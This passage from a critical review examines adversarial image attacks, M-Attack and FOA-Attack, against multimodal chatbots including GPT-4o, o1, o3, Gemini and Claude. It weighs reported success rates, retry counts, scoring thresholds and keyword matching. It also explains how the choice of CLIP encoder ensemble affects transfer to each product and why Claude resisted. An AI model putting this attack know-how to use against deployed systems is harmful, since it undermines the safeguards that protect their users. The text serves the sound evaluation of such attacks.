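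Part of FOA-Attack's lead over M-Attack comes from extra attempts. It starts with three clusters and tries again with five if the attack fails. With three clusters only, it succeeded on 76 of 100 photographs on GPT-4o, compared with 73 for M-Attack. The second attempt raised this to 81, and two more would have raised it to 84. Chouldechova and colleagues criticized jailbreak studies for comparing methods with unequal numbers of attempts, and this is a mild case of the same problem. With equal attempts, the lead is three photographs, which is too small to show that matching the patches helps.

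### How far "over 90%" holds

Li and colleagues claim in their subtitle success rates of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. On 100 photographs, with the 0.3 threshold, the rates were 95%, 95% and 94%. On 1,000 photographs, the rate on GPT-4o was 86.8% at 0.3 and 61.4% at 0.5, so about a quarter of the photographs counted as successes only because the threshold was low. Jia and colleagues got nearly the same results when they ran M-Attack themselves, which makes these figures more reliable than most in this literature.

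Li and colleagues also scored the answers by matching keywords, which they propose as a more objective measure. For a picture of a child eating cake, the keywords might be "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o's answers matched at least one keyword for 82% of the photographs, more than half of them for 54%, and all of them for 13%. None of the three OpenAI models reached 90%, even when one matching keyword was enough. On these figures, M-Attack usually got GPT-4o to describe something related to the target, and often its main subject, but seldom the whole scene.

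Even the stricter figures show a more serious weakness than Dong and colleagues found. M-Attack made GPT-4o describe the target's subject in place of the original for about 60% of photographs. The 2023 rule counted any wrong object as a failure, so it would include these answers, yet the failure rate on GPT-4V that year was only 45%. Better attacks could explain the rise even if GPT-4o was no easier to fool than GPT-4V.

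Reasoning gave little protection either. M-Attack succeeded on 94% of photographs with o1 and 95% with GPT-4o. With Claude 3.7, it succeeded on 35% with extended thinking and 37% without it. FOA-Attack succeeded on 81 of 100 photographs with both GPT-4o and o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model. Both groups suggest that the models reason only in text and that the reasoning and ordinary versions have similar vision components. This agrees with what McDonald and colleagues found by retraining an encoder, although nobody outside the companies can check which encoders their models use.

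### Why Claude was harder to attack

The Claude models resisted both new attacks much better than the GPT and Gemini models, most likely because Claude's vision components differ more from the surrogates. When Li and colleagues removed one CLIP encoder at a time, the effect depended on the chatbot. Without the largest encoder, success on GPT-4o fell from 95% to 66% and on Gemini 2.0 from 78% to 39%. Without the encoder that divides pictures into the largest patches, success on Claude 3.5 fell from 26% to 3%, while success on GPT-4o hardly changed. Adding BLIP-2's encoder to the ensemble helped against GPT-4o and Gemini but hurt against Claude.

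So an attacker may need a different ensemble for each product, and a low success rate with one ensemble is weak evidence of how another will do. Liu and colleagues had already reached 73% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 with twelve encoders, while Li and colleagues reported 29% with three. The two tests used different scoring rules and targets, but the gap makes it unlikely that Claude's lower rates in 2025 came from a general resistance to altered images.
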